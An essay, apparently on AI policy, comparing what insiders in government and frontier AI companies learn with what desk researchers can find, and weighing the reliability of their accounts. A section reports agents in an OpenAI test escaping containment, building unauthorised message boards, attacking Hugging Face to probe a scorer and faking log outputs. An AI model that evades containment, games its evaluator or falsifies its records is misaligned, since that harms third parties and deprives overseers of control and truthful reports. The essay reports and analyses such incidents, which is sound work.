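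Ball also learned that outsiders misjudge which proposals are difficult. In *Navigating AI Policy* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), a podcast interview from his last day in the job, he said that some items that look difficult were easy because the agency concerned already wanted them. Much of the effort went into fitting each action to the agency's staff and budget. A researcher could have learned most of this by asking agency employees. Ball gave no examples and said he could not share internal deliberations, so outsiders cannot check how often the easy items looked hard.

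Wagstaff's account has more of the detail that Ball had to leave out. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2025) describes creating a bill from scratch after a career of writing research papers, and wondering whether there was a flowchart. The bill, the Consumers LEARN AI Act, would require the Commerce Department to develop a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI and to run a public campaign. Kelly's office then looked for a Republican to co-lead it, ideally one on the Senate Commerce Committee.

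The replies were mixed. One office objected that Kelly was not on the Commerce Committee, and another was focused on a different AI topic. Someone asked whether the bill could cost nothing. One senator's staff did not want to co-lead but might co-sponsor. Eventually Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota agreed to co-lead, and he and Kelly introduced the bill on July 30, 2024.

A list of committee members would have been enough to predict the objection about Commerce. Finding out which offices were busy with another AI topic required only that someone ask them. Contacts may also have helped. According to Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023), Rounds's office was one of the six that took a fellow from Wagstaff's AAAS cohort, though Wagstaff does not say whether that made the conversation easier.

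The bill did not pass in that Congress. In May 2025, Kelly and Rounds joined two other senators in introducing a version that merged it with a similar bill. The new text includes a five-year campaign but no national strategy. It also appropriates no money, a change hinted at by the office that had asked about a cost of zero. In February 2026, Wagstaff's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* still gave that reintroduction as the latest step. Wagstaff therefore learned firsthand how to get a bill introduced, but getting one enacted may take different knowledge.

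The main lessons in Booth's *Lessons Learned as an AI Policy Advisor in the United States Senate* (2025) come from statutes. Booth points out that banks and lenders increasingly rely on technology companies for cloud computing and AI models. Five of the seven US financial regulators have the authority to examine and regulate these vendors. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, whose work concerns mortgages, is one of the two that do not. Booth calls the solution simple: Congress should give the agency that authority.

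A desk researcher could have found this gap by comparing seven sets of legal powers, so finding it did not require tacit knowledge. The committee job probably gave Booth a reason to look and colleagues who knew where the gap was. The remedy is simple to draft, but Booth's summary does not cover who opposes it or why Congress has left the gap open, which are the things an insider should know best.

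Booth also says it is a misconception that AI is largely unregulated in the United States. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 never mentions AI, but it requires a lender that turns down an applicant to explain why. Booth thinks this effectively rules out deep learning for such decisions. That is a strong reading, since a lender could try to explain a complex model's decisions after the fact. Wagstaff, a fellow in the same cohort, told an audience in 2026 that the country has "almost no federal AI regulation (so far)". Both can be right, because Booth is counting general laws that apply to AI and Wagstaff is counting laws about AI. But a newcomer's idea of what Congress still needs to do would depend heavily on which of them they learned from.

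Two of Ball's predictions count against the idea that insiders judge feasibility better. In December 2024, while still a think tank researcher, he correctly told reporters that a moratorium on state AI laws would not work politically. Congress considered one in 2025 and dropped it. When Frazier and colleagues asked whether the White House had changed his mind on the subject, he said no. But while working in the White House, he expected critics to attack the Action Plan from every direction and was surprised when it was well received. Two cases are limited evidence, and Ball was unusually well connected for a researcher.

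### How officials think

The accounts agree that officials have very little time. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that a White House staffer may have 20 or 30 minutes to think about a question on the first day, closer to 10 by the second week, and five, with luck, by the end of the first month. In that time, the staffer might have to tell a department how to spend $27 million within three months, under legal restrictions the staffer is supposed to know already. These figures are impressions, and in an interview Ball spoke of having 20 minutes or an hour for a complicated decision.

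Ball concludes that people should arrive in government with their policy ideas almost finished. He did most of the research behind the Action Plan before he joined. He told Statecraft that the White House chief of staff looks about 10 days ahead. None of this is tacit knowledge, and congressional staff told the Belfer Center much the same when they asked for short, timely material from outside. Working in government may still teach something that reading does not, since many researchers know that officials are busy but still send them 40 pages.

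Officials also spend a lot of effort predicting one another. The White House personnel office asked Ball whether he could predict the president's position on a subject the two had never discussed, such as how common-law liability should apply to AI, and argue convincingly for his answer. This resembles applying "never surprise the chair" to a new case. A list of the president's past statements helps, but someone still has to work out what they imply about the new subject.

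Ball used a language model to try to extend such a list for the agencies. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he would describe a general idea, without the text of the plan, and ask the model to simulate an interagency meeting about it. For instance, he might ask what a veteran lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission would object to. He thought this could replace roughly the first couple of meetings on a topic.

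If that is right, much of what agency officials will say is predictable from public text, which supports Taber's doubt that collective knowledge has to stay tacit. Ball does not report how often the simulated objections matched the real ones, and he still had to go through months of real clearance. But a desk researcher who only wants the prediction can run the same exercise with much stronger models than Ball had in 2025.

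Segerie's lessons are mostly about how to behave in a meeting. He describes three approaches. In "bazooka" mode, the visitor delivers prepared talking points regardless of what the official needs. The "useful assistant" listens, finds out what the official is working on that month and sends a short note about it, even if the topic is not the visitor's main concern. Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to that concern, and the visitor moves into the third role, that of a trusted adviser.

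He started out with the bazooka, and thinks it can still work on legislators, because there are hundreds of them and one bad meeting does little harm. It can do a lot of harm when there are only three or four people to meet and they all talk to one another.

These approaches take a minute to explain, so the general lesson is no longer tacit, if it ever was. The skill lies in noticing what the official needs, which Segerie's examples suggest is often protection from political risk. In a typical note, he tells an adviser that a phrase is safe to use because another official document already contains it. CeSIA also commissioned a poll in which French respondents favoured "red lines" for AI by nine to one, and Segerie uses it to show advisers that they can safely support the idea. Anyone can read the poll and the documents, but Segerie learned from the meetings what officials wanted them for.

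One of his claims is based on a count as well as on experience, and an outsider could have discovered it through desk research. CeSIA studied its LinkedIn posts and found that the vast majority of likes came from people already in its own community, and that only direct messages had reached policymakers.

### What they lost by going inside

Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he may have known more about the leading AI companies before he joined the government than after, though he was not certain and had not thought about it enough. He had friends among the companies' researchers. Those conversations became harder once he had a government email address, because the researchers grew nervous and wanted to bring in their company's policy staff, who brought a script. Companies did share non-public information with him in meetings, and some of it was very important to his decisions.

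The Paperwork Reduction Act also made it harder for officials to gather information. An official who wants to ask more than nine members of the public, including companies, for the same information must first go through a formal process. Meanwhile, about 20 government employees might each ask an AI company how much electricity it expected to need, without knowing about the others. Ball cites the nine-person rule as something a newcomer would never guess, though it is in a published law.

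He worried more about drifting away from what he called "ground truth", and had written himself a letter warning of it before he started. He compared government to a glass cube with the whole world shouting in. People inside can hear the shouting but cannot answer normally, and they may gradually become more attuned to the system's logic than to the world outside. He missed having peers criticise his ideas in public. He also told Frazier and colleagues that a White House staffer has to stay within positions the West Wing has agreed, and cannot try on ideas "like hats". He left partly to get that freedom back.

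This is the closest any of the four comes to describing narrowed vision from the inside. Ball noticed the pull early and left after four months. People who don't notice their thinking narrowing can't report it, so first-person accounts will tend to miss the worst cases.

Lack of time makes this worse. If staff can only use finished ideas, new options have to come from elsewhere. Ball says people in Washington accuse one another of "admiring the problem" when they spend too long trying to understand it. The public sent more than 10,000 comments on the Action Plan, and he told Statecraft that a small number were extremely useful, including some on electricity for data centres. Groups representing dairy farmers raised points about AI that he would never have thought of. He wanted a section on agriculture but left it out because he felt sure of too few proposals and had no time to develop more.

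### Work that nobody outside can correct

Segerie estimates that about 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible, consisting of private memos and letters to a single policymaker. He guesses that perhaps 90% of policy work inside administrations is largely invisible too. He thinks people concerned about AI risk undervalue this work because they mostly read about public campaigns, and that funders may underfund it for the same reason.

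A reader who works in the same French circles replied that invisible work gets no feedback to correct it. Nobody can criticise a memo they haven't seen, and an organisation that gives poor advice suffers no loss of reputation. Because there are only three or four people to talk to, one clumsy organisation could also damage access for everyone else, who might never learn why. The reader added that a trusted adviser is tempted to please. Someone who has spent a year becoming welcome in an office has a lot to lose by raising an unwelcome subject, and may slow things down.

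The reader also doubted that CeSIA had caused some of the results the essay seemed to credit to it. Segerie then edited the essay to say that CeSIA had been absent from the vast majority of the rooms in question. He replied that the public can check the results he does claim, or soon will be able to. These include specific amendments to an international reporting framework for AI companies, which he says added questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for unacceptable risk. He had already warned in the essay that an adviser who never says what they really believe risks becoming a sycophant.

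The criticism seems largely right. Private advice gets some feedback, because an official who finds an adviser useless can stop replying, but this mainly weeds out tiresome advisers. An adviser who is pleasant and prompt but wrong about the technology could last for years in an office where nobody can check the advice. Segerie corrected a misleading impression soon after a critic objected in public, and private memos do not get that kind of scrutiny. CeSIA's own measure of success does not provide that scrutiny either. It counts how often official documents take up the centre's recommendations, which critics say mostly rewards proposals that were already politically acceptable.

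The reader suggested that advisers do just as much inside work but set out their actual reasons, so that officials trust them for being right rather than for providing political cover. This would help most where the official can judge those reasons. In an office without technical staff, someone else would also have to see the adviser's memo.

### How far to trust the accounts

The people who wrote these accounts were not typical researchers before they entered government. Booth told Brown CS (2024) that small policy questions had begun to bother her when she worked at Google, before graduate school. Ball got his job after he published proposals for the incoming administration and people about to join it contacted him. Former officials who seem to have better political judgement than desk researchers may have had it before they entered government.

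They also have reputations and working relationships to protect. Ball promised readers that his essay would contain no gossip, and he kept all his colleagues anonymous. On his last day, he told Frazier and colleagues that everything he cared about deeply had made it into the plan. That may be true, but it would have been hard for him to say otherwise at that point. Segerie says funders neglect a kind of work that his own organisation depends on. Booth founded a summer school that teaches young scientists to work with policymakers, and Wagstaff gave the 2025 talk there. The slides from that talk say that Congress wants to get things right and that individual voices can have a large influence. Fellows who thought their year was a waste are less likely to be invited to speak.

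A news report reposted on belfry.rip says that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia gave substantial support to the AAAS programme behind Booth's and Wagstaff's cohort. Nothing in either account suggests that the sponsors influenced the programme, and Booth came away arguing for stricter regulation.

The post a person holds influences what they think they have learned. After leaving the Senate, Booth gave a talk arguing that consumer protection laws are an "inalienable first defense" for AI safety, according to Bay Area Science (2025). Booth had spent two years on the Banking Committee, which deals with consumer finance. The argument may well be correct, but a fellow who had spent those years on the Armed Services Committee would probably have named a different first defence.

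The most serious weakness is that none of the accounts offers a comparison. Nobody gave Ball's questions to a well-informed outsider.

Booth's summer school could provide a small comparison of this kind. *AI Policy Summer School seeks to build pipeline of AI experts*, from Brown University's Watson School, describes how 20 graduate students spent a week in classrooms and then a week in Washington meeting members of Congress and agency officials. If the organisers asked the students after each week who controlled a particular bill and what was holding it up, the difference in their answers would show how much the meetings had added.

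## What staff of frontier AI companies learn and can say

Soon after leaving the White House, Dean Ball could describe how it wrote the AI Action Plan, as long as he left out names and internal arguments. Someone who leaves a frontier AI company can usually say much less. Much of what they know is a trade secret they have signed an agreement to protect. They may also still own shares that would lose value if they disclosed something damaging. Government officials keep secrets too, but they do not normally have a financial stake in the policy they work on.

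### What only the companies know

Outsiders can test an AI company's models only after it releases them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated and attributed about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

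OpenAI's own staff did not necessarily know about the attack either. The company took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Companies do publish some of their procedures for deciding whether to release a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, internal experts draft a risk report and separate internal reviewers criticise it. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision, then tell the board. The board must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other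 companies' models pose anyway.

An outsider who reads the procedure learns little about the pressures on the people who follow it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, describes them in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the earlier version, Anthropic might have had to pause development if it declared that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed them, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also found that staff disagreed about whether the policy's security standard was meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing model weights. A desk researcher would have struggled to tell whether the company was working toward that goal.

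Knowledge is also unevenly spread inside the companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some employees say they have little more access to advanced models than academics do. Their position is similar to that of the agency officials who negotiated one paragraph of the Action Plan without seeing the rest.

### People who left and people who stayed

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for highly advanced AI, resigned in October 2024. In a post explaining why, he wrote that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He also wanted to publish more freely than he could at OpenAI.

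People who left later described more specific pressures. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI, argued that even a company that wants to be careful has to speed up when others cut corners. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI in September 2025, and WIRED reported in December that he had told colleagues his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for him and others there to act on their values.

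The most widely read statement came from Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). His account of his colleagues' reasoning, in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, is more informative about Anthropic. He says that people there understand the stakes but believe they must build the technology themselves because nobody else will act responsibly.

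These statements mostly concern motives and pressures, which outsiders cannot easily check. But people in different jobs at two companies have described similar pressures over two years, so they are probably not all reacting to one bad manager. The sample is skewed, because people who leave happy rarely publish their reasons. Some who left also now have other interests to promote. Brundage founded a nonprofit that calls for outside audits of AI companies, and Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks for them. In Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Adler says many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to "get everyone killed", though he himself worked at OpenAI. Three former Anthropic employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to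 more than 5,000 people.

Many of the people who stayed share these worries. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. By late July, 1,134 people at frontier AI companies, 533 of them at Anthropic, had signed a statement calling for an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, but 267 signatories kept their names private.

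People who stay often argue that they can achieve more from inside, and Karnofsky makes the most detailed case. Anthropic wanted its models to resist "jailbreaks", tricks that could get a model to help with things like making biological weapons, and this required work from many teams with different managers and priorities. Karnofsky thinks the company would not have got as far without something like the Responsible Scaling Policy, which made resistance to jailbreaks a public goal backed by the company's leaders. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. Still, an outside campaigner would have found it hard to learn which kind of requirement could get so many teams to cooperate.

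Karnofsky has a large stake in Anthropic. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and Nolan puts the company's market value at about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November. Careful people may need to stay in the race, but that belief is also convenient for anyone who owns part of a competing company.

### What stops them from saying more

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company or mention that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. After the journalist Kelsey Piper reported the terms in Vox in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from them.

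Anthropic had used similar clauses in severance agreements but dropped them after the criticism of OpenAI, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic now promises that no such clause will stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

Employees still have to keep technical and commercial secrets, and companies review what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering. Researchers could much more easily make claims about AI's benefits than about its downsides. Some avoided projects they didn't expect to pass review. Over time, this could narrow what the company itself knows, because nobody does that research.

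Two sets of whistleblower rules now give staff some protection. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

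These rules work best for someone who knows of a clear danger or violation. An employee who thinks colleagues are under pressure to be optimistic about a model may have nothing to report. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify for California's new protection.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment, made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the idea that Anthropic would pause on its own if it lacked those safeguards. The company now publishes safety goals, grades its own progress, and issues a risk report every three to six months. It promises to delay a highly capable model only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead or when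 all its close competitors have strong safety measures.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, identifies two justifications for the change. The main one is that if careful developers pause while competitors carry on, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The second justification in the GovAI analysis is that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, which is the pressure Karnofsky felt.

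Critics said that Anthropic had broken a promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky had already said that a voluntary pause was never a core goal. The original proposal, which he developed with METR in 2023, let a company continue if others were rushing ahead. But he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. On this question, contacts at the company seem to have misled people. A desk researcher who noted that Anthropic could revise the policy at any time would have predicted its future better than someone who trusted those conversations.

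On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement it had organised with a broad group of critics. *The MisAnthropic Statement* calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI after it had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, but also people who run their own AI companies.

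The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and Karnofsky defended at length. It better describes a revision in May 2025, when Anthropic decided that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing model weights, and activated the standard the same month. Anthropic listed the change in the policy's log and argued that such thefts had little effect on the risks in question, but few outsiders would have noticed.

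### Learning or drift

People at Anthropic learned that the evidence may not settle whether a model's risk is low or high, which nobody could have known in 2023. In May 2025, the company activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from its models was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. The old policy had assumed a fairly clear line between safe and dangerous models. Without that line, staff would have found it hard to apply, and a pause might have looked like a false alarm.

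But this lesson does not by itself justify dropping the pause. If staff were under pressure to say a model had not crossed a threshold, Anthropic could have asked an outside body to decide. Karnofsky would probably answer that pausing unilaterally is a bad idea even when the verdict is accurate, because some competitors would treat the pause as an opportunity. The decision therefore rests mainly on the argument about competition, which required little inside knowledge. The 2023 proposal had already discussed that problem, and another commenter thought it had been obvious from the start that incentives would force Anthropic to give up its commitments.

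Karnofsky also took the weak political will to slow AI as given. The same commenter objected that Anthropic's leaders help determine that will through their public statements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives of frontier companies were calling for a slowdown by mid-September. Senator Bernie Sanders was also promising a bill to pause AI development. A slowdown had become easier to discuss in mainstream politics than it had been in February, though neither the executives' calls nor Sanders's promise amounted to a law.

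Anthropic loosened the rule when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The timing looks like drift toward the company's interest, but it could also reflect learning, since people tend to discover how burdensome a requirement is when they start trying to meet it.

It would be more revealing to check whether the company acts on lessons that make its own work harder. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company publishes a log of the changes between versions. An outsider could record whether each change made the policy stricter, and whether the stricter rules would slow the company down. If people at Anthropic are learning, some of their lessons should lead to rules that slow it down.

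Another test is to ask people who have the same information but no financial interest in Anthropic. The new policy provides for such external reviewers, who see a nearly unredacted risk report and can publish their disagreements. If several of them concluded that a unilateral pause would do more harm than good, that would be much stronger evidence of learning. For now, it seems likely that Anthropic's staff learned something real about measuring risk, but reached a conclusion about pausing that the company's commercial position would have favoured anyway.

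### Six days at OpenAI

Outsiders sometimes get temporary access to a company. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work in its offices for a total of six days between late July and mid-August 2026. They studied about 1,300 logs of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

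OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents communicated on an improvised message board. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that the agents attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to the hacking test, as press accounts had described. The agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running that check. About 7% of the agents had also faked some outputs in their own logs, though METR found only small tests of the technique.

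This supports the weak version of the practitioners' claim. Three visitors learned a great deal in six days, mostly from records that OpenAI could have shown to anyone. Talking to staff also helped; for example, several researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, before the period the visitors could investigate.

OpenAI set the limits of the work. It chose the dates and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had requested. The visitors could not investigate whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private report had contained more than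 100.

The visitors had so much material and so little time that they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. METR found that the model's analyses often presented the reviewed agent's perspective uncritically, and METR could not rule out that some were deliberately misleading.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, it acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies. It knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. Semi-insiders of all kinds face this pressure, but few describe it so openly.

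A commenter on the report argued that nobody should call it independent. That seems too harsh on the findings. OpenAI twice invited the visitors back to fill gaps in their data, and METR could tell readers whether it thought a redaction had removed something important. The terms were also better than those of an earlier review of OpenAI's safety tests, which METR (2025) needed the company's approval to publish. The criticism is fairer about the questions, since OpenAI could veto what the visitors asked. The commenter would prefer investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and would consider a law that forces companies to grant it after serious incidents, which would mean investigators didn't have to worry about being invited back.

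## Ethnographies, interviews and exit debriefs of officials

METR's visitors had six days at OpenAI. Social scientists have spent months watching officials work, or hours questioning them, to learn what officials know but rarely write down. If they succeed, they cast serious doubt on the strong version of the practitioners' claim, because they have obtained and published the knowledge without making a career inside.

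Louise Shaxson and colleagues mention only a few ethnographies of how British civil servants use evidence. The studies below concern crime, health and science policy, so they are better evidence of how policy offices work in general than of what AI policy staff know.

### Six months in a British policy team

In 2009 the criminologist Alex Stevens worked for six months as a policy adviser in a civil service team advising the top of the British government on crime and social policy. In *Telling policy stories* (Stevens, 2011), he describes doing the ordinary work of a middle-ranking official, writing notes as soon as he could afterwards, and interviewing five colleagues at the end. He asked his own team for permission to write about them, but did not ask everyone else he observed, because he thought asking would change how they behaved.

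Stevens's colleagues took evidence seriously, and one called it "a prerequisite for policy". But they had far more of it than they could use. He counted 15 types, including evaluations, opinion polls and the television drama *The Wire*, and people usually looked for it on Google. Very little of it showed what they should do, what it would cost or who would be worse off. They picked out the pieces that made a persuasive story.

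In one document, the team wanted to argue for urgent action on a problem and asked Stevens to describe its scale in monetary terms. His draft made clear that the research was very uncertain. Colleagues quickly removed the caveats, and he tried to restore some whenever the draft came back to him. When an analyst in another department objected to the numbers, the official in charge replied that they were reliable because an academic, Stevens, had produced them. Stevens said he would never have published them without the caveats. The headline estimate in the final version had already appeared in a government report but had no evidence behind it. Some of the caveats went into an annex.

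A desk researcher could have traced the estimate back to the earlier report, but no further. Nothing in the published document revealed the argument over the caveats or Phillip's explanation that "we need to sell the policy". Estimates of the risks from AI are also very uncertain, so officials who write about them are probably tempted to play down the uncertainty too. Stevens warns, though, that the topics he studied were highly politicised and that officials may treat evidence differently elsewhere.

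Over drinks, colleagues also told him that to get ahead he should avoid specialising, make himself useful and find senior supporters. One man recalled working early in his career on a prominent policy that was not working. His boss jokingly invited him to suggest a rethink and "see how far that takes you in your career".

Stevens felt this pressure himself. When he told a team meeting that current policies were failing, nobody disagreed, but Phillip said he would love to see Stevens tell a minister that, and people laughed. On another occasion, the academic Richard Wilkinson presented senior officials with evidence that inequality causes a wide range of social problems. The officials who led the discussion called the talk "compelling" and "convincing". The next morning Stevens emailed his colleagues to ask what policies should follow from it. Nobody replied, though the man who sat opposite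 him asked, "didn't we already know that?" Stevens asked why, in that case, they were doing nothing about it, and got no answer.

The colleague still had the idea but didn't use it, so this is not quite narrowed vision. A closer example came when Stevens raised inequality in a meeting about reducing a social problem, and someone told him that "the Gini coefficient is not a policy lever that we can pull". The Gini coefficient measures income inequality, which governments change through taxes and benefits. The remark was true of the team itself, but the team was supposed to advise the people who controlled taxes and benefits.

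### Unwritten rules at the Department of Health

Jo Maybin, who worked for a health think tank, explains in her doctoral thesis, *Knowledge and Knowing in Policy Work* (Maybin, 2013), why she had to give up her plan to follow a single policy document through England's Department of Health from conception to publication. Interviews were easy to arrange once a sympathetic contact had given her an internal directory, and 23 of the 26 people she approached agreed.

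Meetings were much harder to get into. The mid-ranking officials who developed the policies looked uncomfortable when she asked to attend, and several told her to find a senior sponsor. The first one she approached agreed in principle to talk but never returned her calls. A year after she began asking, an official suggested that she shadow his boss. She eventually persuaded the boss to let her follow one of his teams to meetings over several months, though she had to chase the team's leader for each invitation. In all, she collected 60 hours of interviews and observation, about half of it in meetings.

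Maybin learned from these difficulties that officials with a proposal also needed a senior patron. She worked out several other unwritten rules. Officials should link a proposal to something powerful people already want, build agreement around it, and prepare for the criticism they expect. They learned these rules through experience, by watching others and from colleagues' stories. One official blamed the failure of an earlier strategy on not having involved senior figures, and said that this time she knew to get the directors on board.

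An experienced lobbyist might find these rules obvious. Still, they were unwritten until an outsider wrote them down, and each takes only a sentence.

Maybin's other main finding is that officials formed their own views largely by visiting services and talking to people. They then used statistics, cost-benefit analyses and well-known academics to persuade colleagues and defend the decision. A desk researcher who reads an impact assessment to learn why the department chose a policy may therefore be reading arguments that officials assembled afterwards.

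Maybin succeeded partly because she had interviewees bring a printout of their calendar for the previous three or four weeks and went through it with them. This kept the conversation on what they had actually done, including routine things they would not have thought to mention. In a later summary, *How proximity and trust are key factors* (2016), she adds that learning through personal contact limits the range of knowledge officials use and causes problems when people change jobs.

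For *Everyday Life in British Government* (2011), the political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes shadowed ministers and permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants, in three departments. He found that they spent much of their day coping with interruptions and keeping up an appearance of calm. Staff in the ministers' private offices maintained that appearance through diaries, routines and good manners. They also explained new problems to one another by telling stories about old ones. Someone who knew only the formal powers of each post would probably have expected its holder to spend more time making decisions.

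### A former Senate aide questions other staff

Sheril Kirshenbaum, who had worked in the US Senate 16 years earlier, interviewed 26 current and former senior congressional staffers in 2022. They had all drafted legislation on science policy; 15 had most recently worked for Democrats and 11 for Republicans. Her dissertation, *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making* (Kirshenbaum, 2024), ranks their sources of scientific information by how often and how favourably they mentioned each one. Party leadership came first, followed by committee staff, the internet, constituents, colleagues, government sources such as the Congressional Research Service, industry lobbyists, academic scientists, think tanks and non-governmental organisations.

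The exact order of the list is uncertain, because Kirshenbaum did all the interviews and most of the analysis herself, and 26 people are too few to reliably rank lobbyists, in seventh place, above academics, in eighth. The top of the list is more convincing, because party positions came up in 25 of the 26 interviews. One Republican said that what the research found mattered less than the question "what are the politics and what can get member votes?"

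One Democratic staffer admitted to her that the team had looked for science to support the party's talking points and had said things that "weren't accurate". Another said lobbyists were appealing because they could say plainly what their side thought and what deal it would accept. A third worried that lobbyists could "run circles around" an office with no institutional memory. These staffers were describing informational capture as people at risk of it, and lobbying disclosure forms would not reveal what they described.

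Kirshenbaum originally asked staffers about climate change, genetically modified organisms and a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. Most knew too little about any of them to approach them differently, and gave nearly the same answers for each. The findings are therefore more likely to apply to AI, where few staff have technical training either.

### Attempts to write it down

Some practitioners have tried to pass on what they know outside formal research. Statecraft, which interviewed Dean Ball after he left the White House, has published many such conversations. In one of them, Kevin Kosar describes more than a decade at the Congressional Research Service, which has about 600 staff and answers questions from any member of Congress. He says the written rules very often differ from how the chambers run day to day. The service teaches classes on procedure, and its experts give confidential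 individual advice. For example, they can coach a junior member who wants to amend a bill that the committee is about to replace with a new version.

Congress has long paid people to teach its unwritten rules, partly in classrooms. But Kosar advises new members to find experts at the service and build long-term relationships with them. The experts also depend on contacts, because they have no power to demand files from an agency. Kosar says the best of them earn the trust of the agencies they study.

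Thomas Kalil, whose whiteboard of principles Ball later heard about, wrote *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (2017), a guide. In one exercise, the reader imagines that the president has offered to call anyone in the world in support of a good idea, and must decide whom the president should call and what to ask them to do. The exercise is useful because many proposals fail it immediately. People learn from it to look for a particular person with the power to act, but they still have to find out who that is.

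A more systematic attempt began in September 2025, when large numbers of federal employees were leaving because of the Trump administration's cuts. *Platform invites departing feds to send Congress advice* (Bravender, 2025) reports that a group of nonprofits launched a project to collect their advice for Congress. The project gathered structured accounts from 50 people, according to POPVOX Foundation's *Departure Dialogues*. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Departure Dialogues Project* explains that participants could record a video interview without an interviewer or fill in a questionnaire.

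Anne Meeker of POPVOX said that many things that seem obvious to people in the executive branch are "absolutely mind-blowing" to people in Congress, according to FedManager's *Platform Gives Departing Feds a Voice on Bottlenecks Between Congress, Agencies*. Collins calls this mismatched saliences, and it shows that insiders in one branch can be outsiders in the other. A questionnaire is a poor way to find these differences. Maybin could stop at a calendar entry and ask why that meeting had happened, but someone alone with a camera has to guess what will surprise the viewer. The organisers may have noticed this problem, since the programme for a later briefing, Niskanen Center's *What breaks after passage*, offered the chance to hear from participants directly.

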